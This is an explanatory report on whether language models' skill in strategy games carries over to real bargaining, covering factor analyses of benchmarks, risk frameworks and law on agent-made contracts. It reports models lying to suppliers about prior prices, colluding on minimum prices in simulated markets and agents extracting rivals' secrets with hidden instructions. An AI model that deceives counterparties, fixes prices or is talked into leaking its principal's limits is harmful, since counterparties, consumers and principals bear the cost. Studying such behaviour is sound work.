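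Nobody appears to have ranked the same models in an alliance game such as Diplomacy and in deals involving real goods. A comparison of a dozen models would be weak evidence that skill carries over, because models that are better in general tend to be better at both. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between models' negotiation scores and their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) found that models with higher scores on standard tests usually got better prices, with exceptions.

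Suppose general ability has a correlation of 0.9 with success in games and 0.93 with success in bargaining. If games and bargaining have nothing else in common, we should still expect a correlation between them of

0.9 × 0.93 ≈ 0.84

To find out whether they share anything more, we can calculate the correlation that remains among models of equal general ability:

(r − 0.9 × 0.93) / √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.93²))

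where r is the observed correlation between games and bargaining. If r is 0.90, the result is about 0.39. With twelve models, the margin of error runs from about −0.27 to 0.80, so an impressive correlation of 0.90 would leave us unsure whether games reveal anything about bargaining that a general knowledge test doesn't. Models from the same company also tend to resemble each other, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

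Shadarevian and colleagues did make this kind of adjustment, by holding constant the models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. The correlation between the betting games and the six new games combined was still 0.90, with a margin of error from 0.34 to 1.00. This suggests the games measure something LMArena doesn't. But votes on LMArena partly reflect which style of answer people like, so models with equal ratings may still differ in how well they reason. And since only one of the six games was a negotiation, the correlation shows little about negotiation in particular.

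### Do tactics that win games also win deals?

Tactical advice doesn't always carry over even from one game to another. In *SocialGym*, models played against themselves, wrote down what they had learned, and read these notes before later games. Notes from the same game raised GPT-5 mini's rating by an average of 51 points across three hidden-role games. Notes from the other two games lowered it by 13 points, which could be due to chance, and lowered Qwen3-32B's by 45.

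Real deals differ from most of these games in ways that change which tactics work:

| | In a typical alliance game | In a typical business deal |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | End with the game | May last for years |
| Promises | Nobody can enforce them | A court can enforce a contract |
| Preferences | The rules set everyone's goal | Each side has to find out what the other wants, and sometimes what it wants itself |
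| Walking away | A player can change allies but can't leave | Either side can leave and use its best alternative |
| Gains | A player wins by doing better than the others | Both sides can do well |

A lasting relationship makes lying more expensive. If the other side will leave when it discovers a lie, the lie pays only if

extra gain now > chance of discovery × value of the future deals

Suppose a supplier gains 20 a year from a customer who will stay for another five years unless they catch the supplier lying, and a false claim would bring in an extra 10 now. The future deals are worth 100, so lying pays only if the chance of discovery is below 10%. A player who lies on the last turn of Diplomacy doesn't risk this kind of loss, because there are no future deals.

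Contracts make some of the skills that win Diplomacy less valuable. A Diplomacy player has to judge whether an ally will send the promised support, while a buyer with a good contract can often rely on the courts. The buyer needs to notice what the contract leaves out, which no one can learn from a game without contracts. Enforcement also makes new trades possible, such as a payment that depends on a later approval.

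Games that fix everyone's goal give players no practice at discovering what the other side wants. This may matter less than it seems. The Microsoft researchers found that better negotiation results correlated with skill at predicting the other party's next action, which games give plenty of practice at, but not with skill at inferring its preferences. An agent also has to know what the person it represents wants, though, and in Anthropic's book-trading experiment, Project Swap, poor information about this limited the results more than poor bargaining did.

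The option to walk away can be missing from bargaining exercises too. Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers scored −0.3 if they failed to reach a deal and at least 0 even for the worst contract, so a seller trained this way never has a reason to leave. It might accept 50 for a used machine even if a dealer would pay 60.

Competitive scoring can also penalise decisions that make sense in business. In *SocialGym*'s bargaining game, GPT-5 mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half of the tokens, while GPT-4o rejected 78% of them. Accepting is a mistake in a contest where the player with more tokens wins, but a company with no better alternative should usually take 40% of a profit rather than hold out for 50% and end up with nothing.

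Ruthless tactics seem to work best in a single negotiation over price with someone who is unlikely to leave. In the MIT competition between negotiating agents, forceful agents claimed more value when price was the only issue, but an agent told to be ruthless did poorly because others walked away.

In Anthropic's markets, where agents traded real goods, telling agents to be tough made little difference. None of these experiments measured how much a reputation for ruthlessness would harm a negotiator over several years, so they may overstate how well such tactics work.

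### Transfer in people

Research on people gives little reason to expect skill at a game to carry over to very different tasks. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?*, pooled earlier studies of schoolchildren and found a modest average benefit from chess lessons. But hardly any of the studies compared chess with another new activity, so the children may have improved because they were doing something new. In the same year, the Education Endowment Foundation published a trial of chess lessons in 100 English primary schools, which found no benefit for mathematics a year after the lessons ended.

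Negotiation training can carry over to new cases if people notice what the cases have in common. In *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* (1999), Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner gave management students two cases that illustrated the same strategy. Students who compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in their own negotiation as students who read them separately. The transfer was fairly near, since the students went from reading about negotiations to taking part in one.

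Simple laboratory games are also poor predictors of what people do elsewhere. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, compared people's choices in games about sharing and trust with their behaviour outside the laboratory, and found that the choices explained very little of that behaviour. These games mainly measure how generous or trusting people choose to be, so they are better evidence about whether a disposition carries over than about whether a skill does.

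Language models may transfer skills more easily than people do. A child might get 30 hours of chess lessons, while a model can play many thousands of games. Models have also been trained on a great deal of text about negotiation before they play, so a game may only need to prompt them to use what they have already learned. If so, they could improve at bargaining after playing a game that involves no bargaining, as the models that practised tic-tac-toe did.

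But training a model on one task can also make it worse at another, in a way that has no obvious parallel in people. Learning to schedule meetings made the Microsoft researchers' model much worse at haggling. Training adjusts parameters that the model uses for everything else, so a model that becomes excellent at a game could become a worse negotiator.

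## Whether strategic skills form one general capability

People use "general strategic capability" in at least three ways. It can mean a common factor, a single ability that leads the same models to do well on many strategic tasks. It can mean the ability to plan and act over long periods in open settings, such as keeping a business profitable for a year. In writing on AI risk, it often means the ability to gain influence over people and institutions.

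Results from negotiation games are mainly evidence about whether strategic skills share a common factor, because researchers can check whether models that win one game also win others. A long game also gives some evidence about long-term planning. Games give very little evidence about power over institutions, since a real institution can investigate an agent, change the rules halfway through or switch it off.

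### Strategy and persuasion in risk frameworks

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six skills that could make an AI system extremely powerful. One is strategising, which means achieving distant goals against intelligent opposition. Another is social manipulation, which could let a system persuade its guards to release it or a government to adopt a policy. Bostrom listed these skills separately, but argued that a system good enough at improving itself, which is also one of the six, could acquire all the others.

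In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers test for nine dangerous capabilities. They listed deception, persuasion, political strategy and long-horizon planning separately. They used "political strategy" to mean the social modelling and planning an actor needs to gain and use political influence among many parties. The game Diplomacy involves some of this, but players don't have to raise money, recruit staff or win legal authority, which take up much of real politics.

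AI companies have since disagreed about whether persuasion belongs in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which dangers they test for. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. It removed persuasion in April 2025 and chose to deal with it through rules on how people may use its products. In September 2025, Google DeepMind expanded its framework to cover harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes situations.

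Whether a company needs a separate test for manipulation depends partly on whether a common factor underlies manipulative skill and a model's other abilities. If they rise together, a jump in ordinary test scores is a fair warning that the model may also have become more manipulative. If they don't, a model with unremarkable scores could still be dangerously persuasive.

### How researchers estimate a common factor

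The idea of a single general capability comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies Spearman's statistics to language models, treating each model as a person taking a set of tests.

The researcher starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescale every column so that it shows how far each model is above or below average. Then they look for the weighted sum

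general score = w₁ × (result on test 1) + w₂ × (result on test 2) + …

that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If every weight is positive and this one sum captures most of the variation, the tests have a strong common factor.

The share it captures depends on how closely the tests are correlated. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the share is

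(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With four tests and a correlation of 0.90, the share is about 92%. But four unrelated tests would still give 25%, so a share of 50% is less impressive for four tests than for forty.

A large share doesn't prove that one ability causes all the results. Krakauer mentions an alternative that psychologists have debated for a century, in which each test draws on many small abilities and different tests happen to share some of them. For example, a contract negotiation and a mathematics exam both require careful reading and arithmetic. Language models also look alike partly because developers train them on much of the same text and try to improve each new model at everything.

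### What the factor studies found

Nearly all of these studies find a strong common factor. Krakauer reports that it captures 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and coding, compared with the usual 40–60% in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor captures 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that the first component captures about half of the variation across a wider range of tests.

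Epoch AI also found a small second component. Models that score high on it are good at using computers and doing office tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because most of the top models were versions of Claude. The component is of borderline statistical significance, but it suggests that the ability to carry out long tasks could be partly separate from the ability to solve hard problems.

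The *ADELE technical blog* lists other studies that found one, two and three factors, and attributes the disagreement to changes in the models and to sets of tests that are too narrow.

Correlations between tests also depend on the range of release dates. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different tests, but warned that including models from many years inflates such figures. A 2025 model will beat a 2019 model on almost any test, so the tests rank them the same way. The tests may agree much less about models of the same age, which matters to someone choosing between two models released this autumn.

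On four tests, Krakauer found that a common factor captured 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer interprets the fall as a sign of growing specialisation. However, the later group has only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways, so the common factor would capture at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Leading models had also come close to full marks on some of the tests, which leaves little real difference to measure.

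These studies mostly use tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and computer use, so they don't settle whether negotiation or alliance games share the factor. Epoch AI's analysis includes Balrog, a set of computer games, which has almost the same weight on the general component as a test of graduate-level science. That suggests skill at planning in a game goes with skill at other reasoning, but these games are single-player and don't test persuading an opponent.

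For games with an opponent, the best evidence comes from the betting games that Shadarevian and colleagues generated by computer. They separated the differences between models that held across all 50 games from those that were specific to particular games. The specific part was 0.34 times as large as the consistent part, so general skill at these games accounted for

1 / (1 + 0.34) ≈ 75%

of the real differences. Without Llama 3.3, which was far worse than the other eleven models, the share was about 61%, with a margin of error from roughly 43% to 88%. Even within one family of two-player card games, a model's average can therefore hide sizeable strengths and weaknesses.

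The evidence on social tasks is older and more limited. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey, describes a 2024 test of social intelligence on which Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters did about equally well. That counts against a single ability that rises with model size. But the survey attributes the lead of the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, mainly to logical and mathematical reasoning, which fits quite well with a common factor behind social and reasoning skills.

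### What a negotiation score adds

Even if negotiation shares the common factor, a negotiation test may reveal little about a model's other abilities beyond what ordinary tests show. The partial correlation, which is the correlation between negotiation scores and scores for another ability among models of equal general ability, can show how much the negotiation test adds.

Here is an invented example. Across many models, scores in negotiation and on a long-horizon task, such as managing a project for months, have a correlation of 0.80. Negotiation has a correlation of 0.85 with a general benchmark, and the long-horizon task has one of 0.90. The partial correlation between negotiation and the long-horizon task is

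(0.80 − 0.85 × 0.90) / √((1 − 0.85²)(1 − 0.90²)) ≈ 0.15

Suppose someone wants to predict which models will manage the project well. These are the shares of the variation in project scores that they could explain:

| What they know about each model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Negotiation score only | 64.0% |
| General benchmark score only | 81.0% |
| Both scores | 81.4% |

A high negotiation score is still a good sign of general ability, but it adds only 0.4 percentage points once the general score is known.

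A company choosing an agent to negotiate would still need to test negotiation, because in this example the general benchmark leaves 28% of the variation in negotiation scores unexplained. A low partial correlation also isn't reassuring about safety, because it would mean that strong negotiators are usually strong at other things too, and a developer who improves a model's general ability should expect it to negotiate better.

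The real partial correlation could be much higher than the invented 0.15, since Shadarevian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between their betting games and six other games. But all their games ran on the same software, and neither figure measures how closely negotiation is related to long-horizon work.

### Cattle Trade

Most games test bluffing, bidding or bargaining separately. Müller and Müller (2026), in *Cattle Trade*, combined them by adapting a German card game for four players. Players collect sets of four animal cards over 50 to 60 turns, and the final score is

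total value of completed sets × number of completed sets

Three sets worth 1,250 in total therefore score 3,750, while the two most valuable sets, worth 1,800 together, score only 3,600. A player has to decide which animals to pursue and when to stop bidding.

Players get animal cards at auction or by challenging a rival who holds the same kind of animal. The challenger puts down money cards face down, some of them worth nothing. The rival can take the money unseen and give up the animal, or make a hidden counteroffer. If the rival counters, the two swap their money and the higher offer wins the animal. A bluff made entirely of worthless cards works only if the rival doesn't counter, so a good player bluffs when the rival seems likely to accept.

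Seven fairly cheap models and three simple programs played 242 games. This table compares six of the models with their ratings on LMArena and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a range of tests into one score:

| Model | Cattle Trade | LMArena | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 1474 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 | 1439 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 1453 | 43 |
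| DeepSeek v3.2 | 23.9 | 1423 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 | 1406 | 44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 1408 | 37 |

The game ranking correlates at only 0.26 with the index ranking, but at 0.89 with the LMArena ranking. Much of the reason for the low correlation with the index is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which ranked second in the game and last on the index. Without it, the correlation with the index rises to 0.70.

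Müller and Müller suggest that the game requires abilities that fixed tests don't measure, such as keeping track of a changing situation. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that every model played the game at low reasoning effort, whereas several of the index scores came from versions that reasoned for longer. GPT-5.4 Nano's index score of 44, for instance, came from its highest reasoning setting. With only six models, the comparison is weak evidence that strategic skill is separate from general ability.

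Cattle Trade may not measure much social skill either. Players can't send messages, and a simple program called TrackerAgent outranked six of the seven models. It records every card and payment it sees, estimates how much money each rival has left and bids just above that. This crude form of opponent modelling requires only careful bookkeeping.

Several models lost through poor discipline. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which came last, once challenged a rival while holding no money cards. It bluffed in 25.7% of its challenges, compared with 8.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, the winner. Gemini 3 Flash mainly bluffed rivals who had run out of money and made large genuine offers to rich ones. It had also done best in the longest games of So Long Sucker, so its strength isn't limited to one game.

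### Running a business for a simulated year

Tests that use simulated businesses come closer to measuring strategic capability in the second sense, planning and acting over long periods. Costs accrue even when the agent does nothing, and a bad order in March can leave it short of cash in June. But the overview in *AutoVend* (2026) shows that most of these tests involve a single business with no rival agents.

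One exception comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end. It has to find suppliers, haggle with them by email and deal with late deliveries and refund requests. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email each other.

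Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results from September. Each model started with $500, and the three newest also played four Arena games against each other:

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
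| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | – |

GPT-6 Sol was well ahead both alone and against rivals, and won three of the four Arena games. Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 finished within $200 of each other in the Arena. These results show little sign of a separate skill at competing, though three models are too few to rule one out. Stocking and pricing may also matter so much that skill at handling rivals hardly affects the result.

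Claude Fable 5.1 is the clearest case of a model being strong in one ability and weaker in another. Artificial Analysis, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found that it scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. Yet it made only about a third as much money. It also ranked below Astra in Shadarevian and colleagues' betting games, although that gap could be due to chance. A general score can therefore be a poor guide to which of two leading models will run a business better.

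Misconduct doesn't explain which models did well. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another, a supplier matched a price that Opus had falsely said it was paying elsewhere. Lying can win a concession, but GPT-6 Astra earned the most and, according to Andon Labs, never lied.

The models' willingness to collude varied as well. Opus 5 fixed prices with its rivals, or tried to, in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times but decided against it each time. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a round in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. A model's profits therefore depend partly on what it is willing to do, so a model that earns less may not be less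 capable.

The best model, GPT-6 Astra, made about a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks a person could make. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives the company's estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. That figure is not an actual human player's result.

### Real businesses and real work

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (December 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with real money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000 and no human help, and that all 15 lost money.

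| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first without selling anything, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. Fable made nearly all the sales, so it may have shown the most commercial skill. Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either. The rules also banned unsolicited messages to potential customers, so the models had little chance to negotiate or persuade. The results mostly show that success in a simulation doesn't guarantee quick success in a real market.

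Similarly, a model that leads in general ability may not be good enough at open-ended office work, let alone at gaining power over an institution. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index, met the standard it expects of its employees. The best models on the index could still be the best workers, so this result doesn't show that skill at work is separate from the common factor.

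### One ability, or many that improve together?

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs results on tasks that look unrelated, so whatever makes a model better at coding also makes it better at bargaining. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds.

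Some evidence favours the deep explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 comparison across ten games, including a negotiation, in which models trained on computer code were much better at strategic reasoning. Epoch AI suggests checking whether results on an unusual test that developers haven't prepared for agree with the general factor. Shadarevian and colleagues came close to doing this when they predicted how models would rank on ten newly generated games, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results. But the games reward logic and calculation, which developers train models on heavily, so we might see the same result even if the contingent explanation is right.

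Several findings support the contingent explanation. The second component that Epoch AI found seems to match Anthropic's focus on coding and long tasks. Training small models on haggling made them worse at negotiating job offers, and several of Anthropic's models judged well alone but badly in groups. Model size also has a weaker effect than it would if scale alone explained ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites a study in which the number of parameters explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor, and size was only loosely related to scores in Diplomacy.

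General ability probably explains most of the large performance gaps, such as the one between Llama 3.3 and GPT-6 Astra in the betting games. Among leading models, special training and differences in behaviour seem to matter enough to change the ranking, as they may have done with Fable 5.1 and Astra.

The two explanations have different implications for safety. If the deep explanation is right, a company trying only to improve a model's programming could also make it better at manipulation, so the company should test for manipulation again after any large general improvement. If the contingent explanation is right, the danger depends more on what developers train for, and companies that sell negotiating or sales agents have a commercial reason to train them to influence people.

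## Letting AI agents bargain for businesses and consumers

Companies already use software to negotiate contracts, but in the best-known systems a language model doesn't decide what to offer. So these systems are weak evidence that language models have strategic skill, though they are good evidence that automated bargaining can be useful.

### Walmart's chatbot and its successors

A large retailer has far more suppliers than its buyers can negotiate with, so most small suppliers get standard terms. Pactum, which started in Estonia in 2019, sells a chatbot that bargains with these suppliers. Walmart was its first customer.

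PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* reports, citing a Pactum press release, that the chatbot reached a deal with 68% of suppliers and saved Walmart an average of 3%. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, which draws on a study of dozens of organisations, reports average savings of 7–10% after Walmart extended the chatbot to larger suppliers and more countries. Neither figure comes from a controlled experiment, and most of the small suppliers had never negotiated with Walmart before. The savings may therefore come from negotiating at all, rather than from the chatbot bargaining better than a person would.

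Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that about 75% of suppliers preferred Walmart's chatbot to a human. Many of them had no human buyer to call, which may explain the preference.

Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach* gives more recent totals for one of its products: over 50,000 negotiations for more than 50 large companies, and over $21 million in discounts. The discounts average only about $420 per negotiation, although many negotiations were about other terms, such as how long the buyer has to pay.

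Payment terms that benefit the buyer can leave the buyer and supplier worse off overall. Suppose a retailer pays a $100,000 bill 30 days later than before. If the retailer can borrow at 5% a year, the delay is worth about $411 to it. If the supplier has to borrow at 12%, the delay costs the supplier about $986, so together they are $575 worse off. Paying early in return for a discount can benefit both. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that some of Walmart's suppliers got earlier payment, or better termination terms, in exchange for concessions.

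Companies differ in how much human approval they require. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes systems at Walmart that settled terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval, while at Maersk, the shipping company, an expert approved the final agreement. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were all using AI negotiators at scale by July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) describes newer competitors to Pactum, some of which had only just begun working with American retailers.

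Consumers' agents mostly shop at fixed prices. An agent can now fill a basket and pay for it, but PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) notes that the retailer decides whether to let it in. In October 2026, Walmart announced a gateway and terms for such agents in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). Haggling is also starting to appear. In *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a Business Times columnist describes how Meta's assistant Muse offered to phone an internet provider and ask for a lower bill.

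### Why fixed code often sets the price

Korjus explains in *The Required Components of Autonomous Negotiations Platform* how Pactum divides the work. The client lists the terms it will negotiate and what each is worth to it. Rule-based code then calculates every offer within the client's limits, while language models personalise messages and gather information about suppliers.

The code can learn what a supplier wants without any theory of mind. It makes several offers that are worth the same to the client, such as a low price with fast payment and a higher price with slow payment, and checks which one the supplier picks.

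To see what a language model could lose by setting the price itself, take the used machine again. The seller will accept no less than 60 and the buyer will pay no more than 100. A standard benchmark for dividing the gain is the Nash bargaining solution, the price p that maximises the product of the two sides' gains:

(p − 60) × (100 − p)

The product of the two sides' gains is 300 at a price of 70, 400 at 80 and 300 at 90, so the solution is 80, and each side gains 20. This version gives both sides equal weight. If a dealer makes the seller a genuine offer of 70, the seller's floor rises to 70 and the solution rises to 85.

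If the seller's agent reveals that it will accept as little as 60, and the buyer's agent keeps its own limit secret, the price may fall from 80 to 61, which would cut the seller's gain from 20 to 1.

Leaks like this are easy to cause. In *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, Pungas, Pactum's chief information officer, describes building the agent that used hidden instructions to extract opponents' offers in the MIT competition. Pungas found that simpler tricks also worked, such as claiming to have lost the paper with the other agent's offers and asking for a reminder. Another was to propose steadily worse terms, along with absurd extras such as bags of chips or wedding invitations, until the other agent accepted the minimum. Martin Rand, a co-founder of Pactum, tells Lyons in *Using AI to Reach Agreement* that language models should be kept away from the price because the other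 side can talk them into revealing their client's secrets. Pactum sells the alternative, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and newer models may be harder to trick than those in the 2025 competition.

A hard price limit in the code isn't enough on its own, because code that only rejects prices below 60 will still allow a sale at 61. It's safer to withhold the floor from the model and have the code set each concession. The agent in fabceolin's *Neuro-Symbolic B2B Negotiation* works this way. A solver accepts, rejects or counters each offer, and the model only reads the other side's messages and writes the replies.

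Fixed code can bargain only over issues that somebody has listed. If nobody listed the delivery date, the agent will never discover that the buyer would pay 30 more to have the machine this week. Opponents can also learn to predict what the code will do. Rand mentions a large supplier whose staff were already answering Pactum's chatbot with something like a spreadsheet formula.

A language model can still help by wording an agent's offers. In *Customer – Software Agent Negotiations Using Large Language Model*, Vahidov and Carbonneau (2025) had people negotiate over phone plans with two versions of a software agent. The version that used a language model to write its offers got better prices.

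### What an agent owes its principal

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. NDTV Profit's summary of the story, *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, says the company wants to understand how lawyers serve their clients while respecting fair outcomes, and is considering how often an agent should consult its user and how far it should trust other agents. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*.

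An agent that asks about everything saves its principal no time, while one that never asks will make expensive mistakes. In principle, it should ask when

chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of interrupting

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of misunderstanding what its principal wants, and each interruption costs the principal $5 worth of time. The expected loss is at most $1 on a $20 book, so the agent should go ahead, but it could be $1,000 on a $20,000 lease, so the agent should ask. However, an agent may not know when it is likely to be wrong. The Claude agent that bought its principal a second, identical snowboard had no reason to suspect a problem. It therefore makes sense to also set some fixed triggers for asking, such as a spending threshold or any term the principal hasn't seen before.

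How hard an agent should push depends partly on whose interests it is meant to serve. Anthropic's book-trading agents were more willing to accept a worse book when they were also told to look after the other participants. That instruction might suit an office event, but a client paying for representation would have reason to object. Realtid notes that the researchers compared agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price. The researchers suggested that agents may need a licensing exam and a test of whether they have understood their client.

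Lawyers also have rules about honesty that could apply to agents. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to the other side. But according to a comment on the rules, statements about the settlement a client would accept don't ordinarily count as statements of material fact. Under a rule like this, a seller's agent could say that 75 is too low when the floor is 60, but couldn't invent a rival buyer.

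Anthropic has also considered having users sign a document that sets out an agent's task and rules, which Realtid compares to a power of attorney. Payment companies are building something similar. Linklaters' *Digital commerce redefined* describes a Google system that uses cryptographically signed "Mandates" to record what a user authorised. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) says that Visa requires companies offering payments by agents to verify the user's instruction and enforce limits that match it.

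A signed mandate can show that an agent had permission to buy a snowboard, but not that its principal needed one. If a buyer's agent proves its authority by showing a mandate to spend up to 100, it also tells the seller the most the buyer will pay. A safer system would confirm that a particular offer is within the agent's authority without revealing the limit.

### Who has to honour the deal?

In the United States, people usually can't escape a contract just because software made it. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The Massachusetts version lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*). Courts can reach this result without deciding whether a machine has intentions, as Mondaq's *Contracting by agent* points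 out.

The law is less clear when an agent exceeds its authority. If an agent with a floor of 60 sells the machine for 55, the buyer can argue that the sale is binding because the seller presented the agent as able to make deals and kept its limit secret. But Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* warns retailers not to assume that they can enforce every purchase by an agent. It can be hard to prove what the customer authorised, and the retailer may bear the cost during the dispute. A customer may also have a claim against the company that provided the agent. Goodwin says that following the card networks' rules doesn't rule out such a claim.

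According to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025), the same act lets users reverse some mistaken transactions. But the rule covers a person's own error in dealing with someone else's system, such as ordering 100 mugs instead of 10 on a website that offers no chance to correct it. It may not help a person whose own agent made the error.

A false statement by an agent can also give the other side grounds to cancel a deal. Under the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, someone can generally cancel a contract if they reasonably relied on a false statement about something important, even if the statement was an honest mistake. A buyer who paid 90 because a seller's agent invented a rival offer may therefore be able to cancel without proving that the model meant to lie. Damages for fraud would be harder to win, because they usually depend on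 what the speaker knew. Revilla and Saenz advise companies to assume that they are responsible for their software's mistakes.

Whether an agent's deal is binding in the European Union depends largely on national contract law. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the EU is considering several options, including adopting a United Nations model law on automated contracts and publishing model contract terms. EU law already prohibits businesses from misleading consumers, and usually gives consumers 14 days to cancel an online purchase. A consumer could use that right to return an unwanted snowboard to a shop, but it doesn't apply to contracts between companies.

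The European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for legislators, has suggested more specific rules. Its members adopted them in April 2025, according to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025), but they aren't law. Article 22 would limit a consumer's responsibility when a digital assistant acts in ways the consumer couldn't reasonably expect. In *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University worried that such rules could be unfair to traders. A trader can't easily tell whether an agent's strange order is a malfunction or an unusual preference.

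### People with weaker agents

In Project Deal, people whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse prices and didn't seem to notice. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the study of the MIT competition, told the Financial Times that agents could give expert help to people who can't afford a professional negotiator. But they could widen the gap if the best agents go mainly to those with the most money.

Whether consumers gain or lose from AI agents depends partly on what the agents replace. A tenant who has always faced a landlord's lawyer alone may benefit from even a mediocre agent. But a tenant whose landlord used to charge everyone the same advertised rent could be worse off if rents become negotiable. Fixed prices protect people who are bad at bargaining, so a regulator could require large sellers to keep offering a fixed price.

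Buying better agents can also leave both sides worse off. Suppose the buyer and seller of the machine each spend 5 on a stronger agent, and the two improvements cancel out. The price stays at 80, but each side gains 15 instead of 20. A regulator that looked only at average prices would miss both this waste and the gap in results between people with strong agents and people with weak ones.

### Agents that fix prices

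Agents can also make deals with each other that harm customers. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers in a Bertrand game, in which customers buy from whoever is cheapest. Every agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could send each other private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

This doesn't require great strategic skill. Suppose n sellers share a total profit of M each round, and anyone who undercuts the others takes nearly all of M once, after which a price war leaves nothing. If the chance of another round is always p, keeping to the agreement pays when

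M / (n × (1 − p)) ≥ M, which means p ≥ 1 − 1/n

Three sellers can sustain collusion only if the chance of another round is at least 67%, and eight sellers need a chance of at least 87.5%. Collusion should therefore be harder in larger groups, but Anthropic doesn't say how its results varied with the number of agents.

When Anthropic removed the private messages, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny using a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching alone doesn't prove it, because honest competitors with the same costs would also end up charging the same price. How far the price stayed above 10 matters more, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

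*Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) reports a small test in which two Gemini agents each decided how much of two products to make. When told to be efficient, the agents split the market after two rounds, each taking one product. When told to dominate the competition, they had only partly specialised after five rounds. One simulation can't establish a general pattern, but it suggests that a company could get an anticompetitive result without asking for it.

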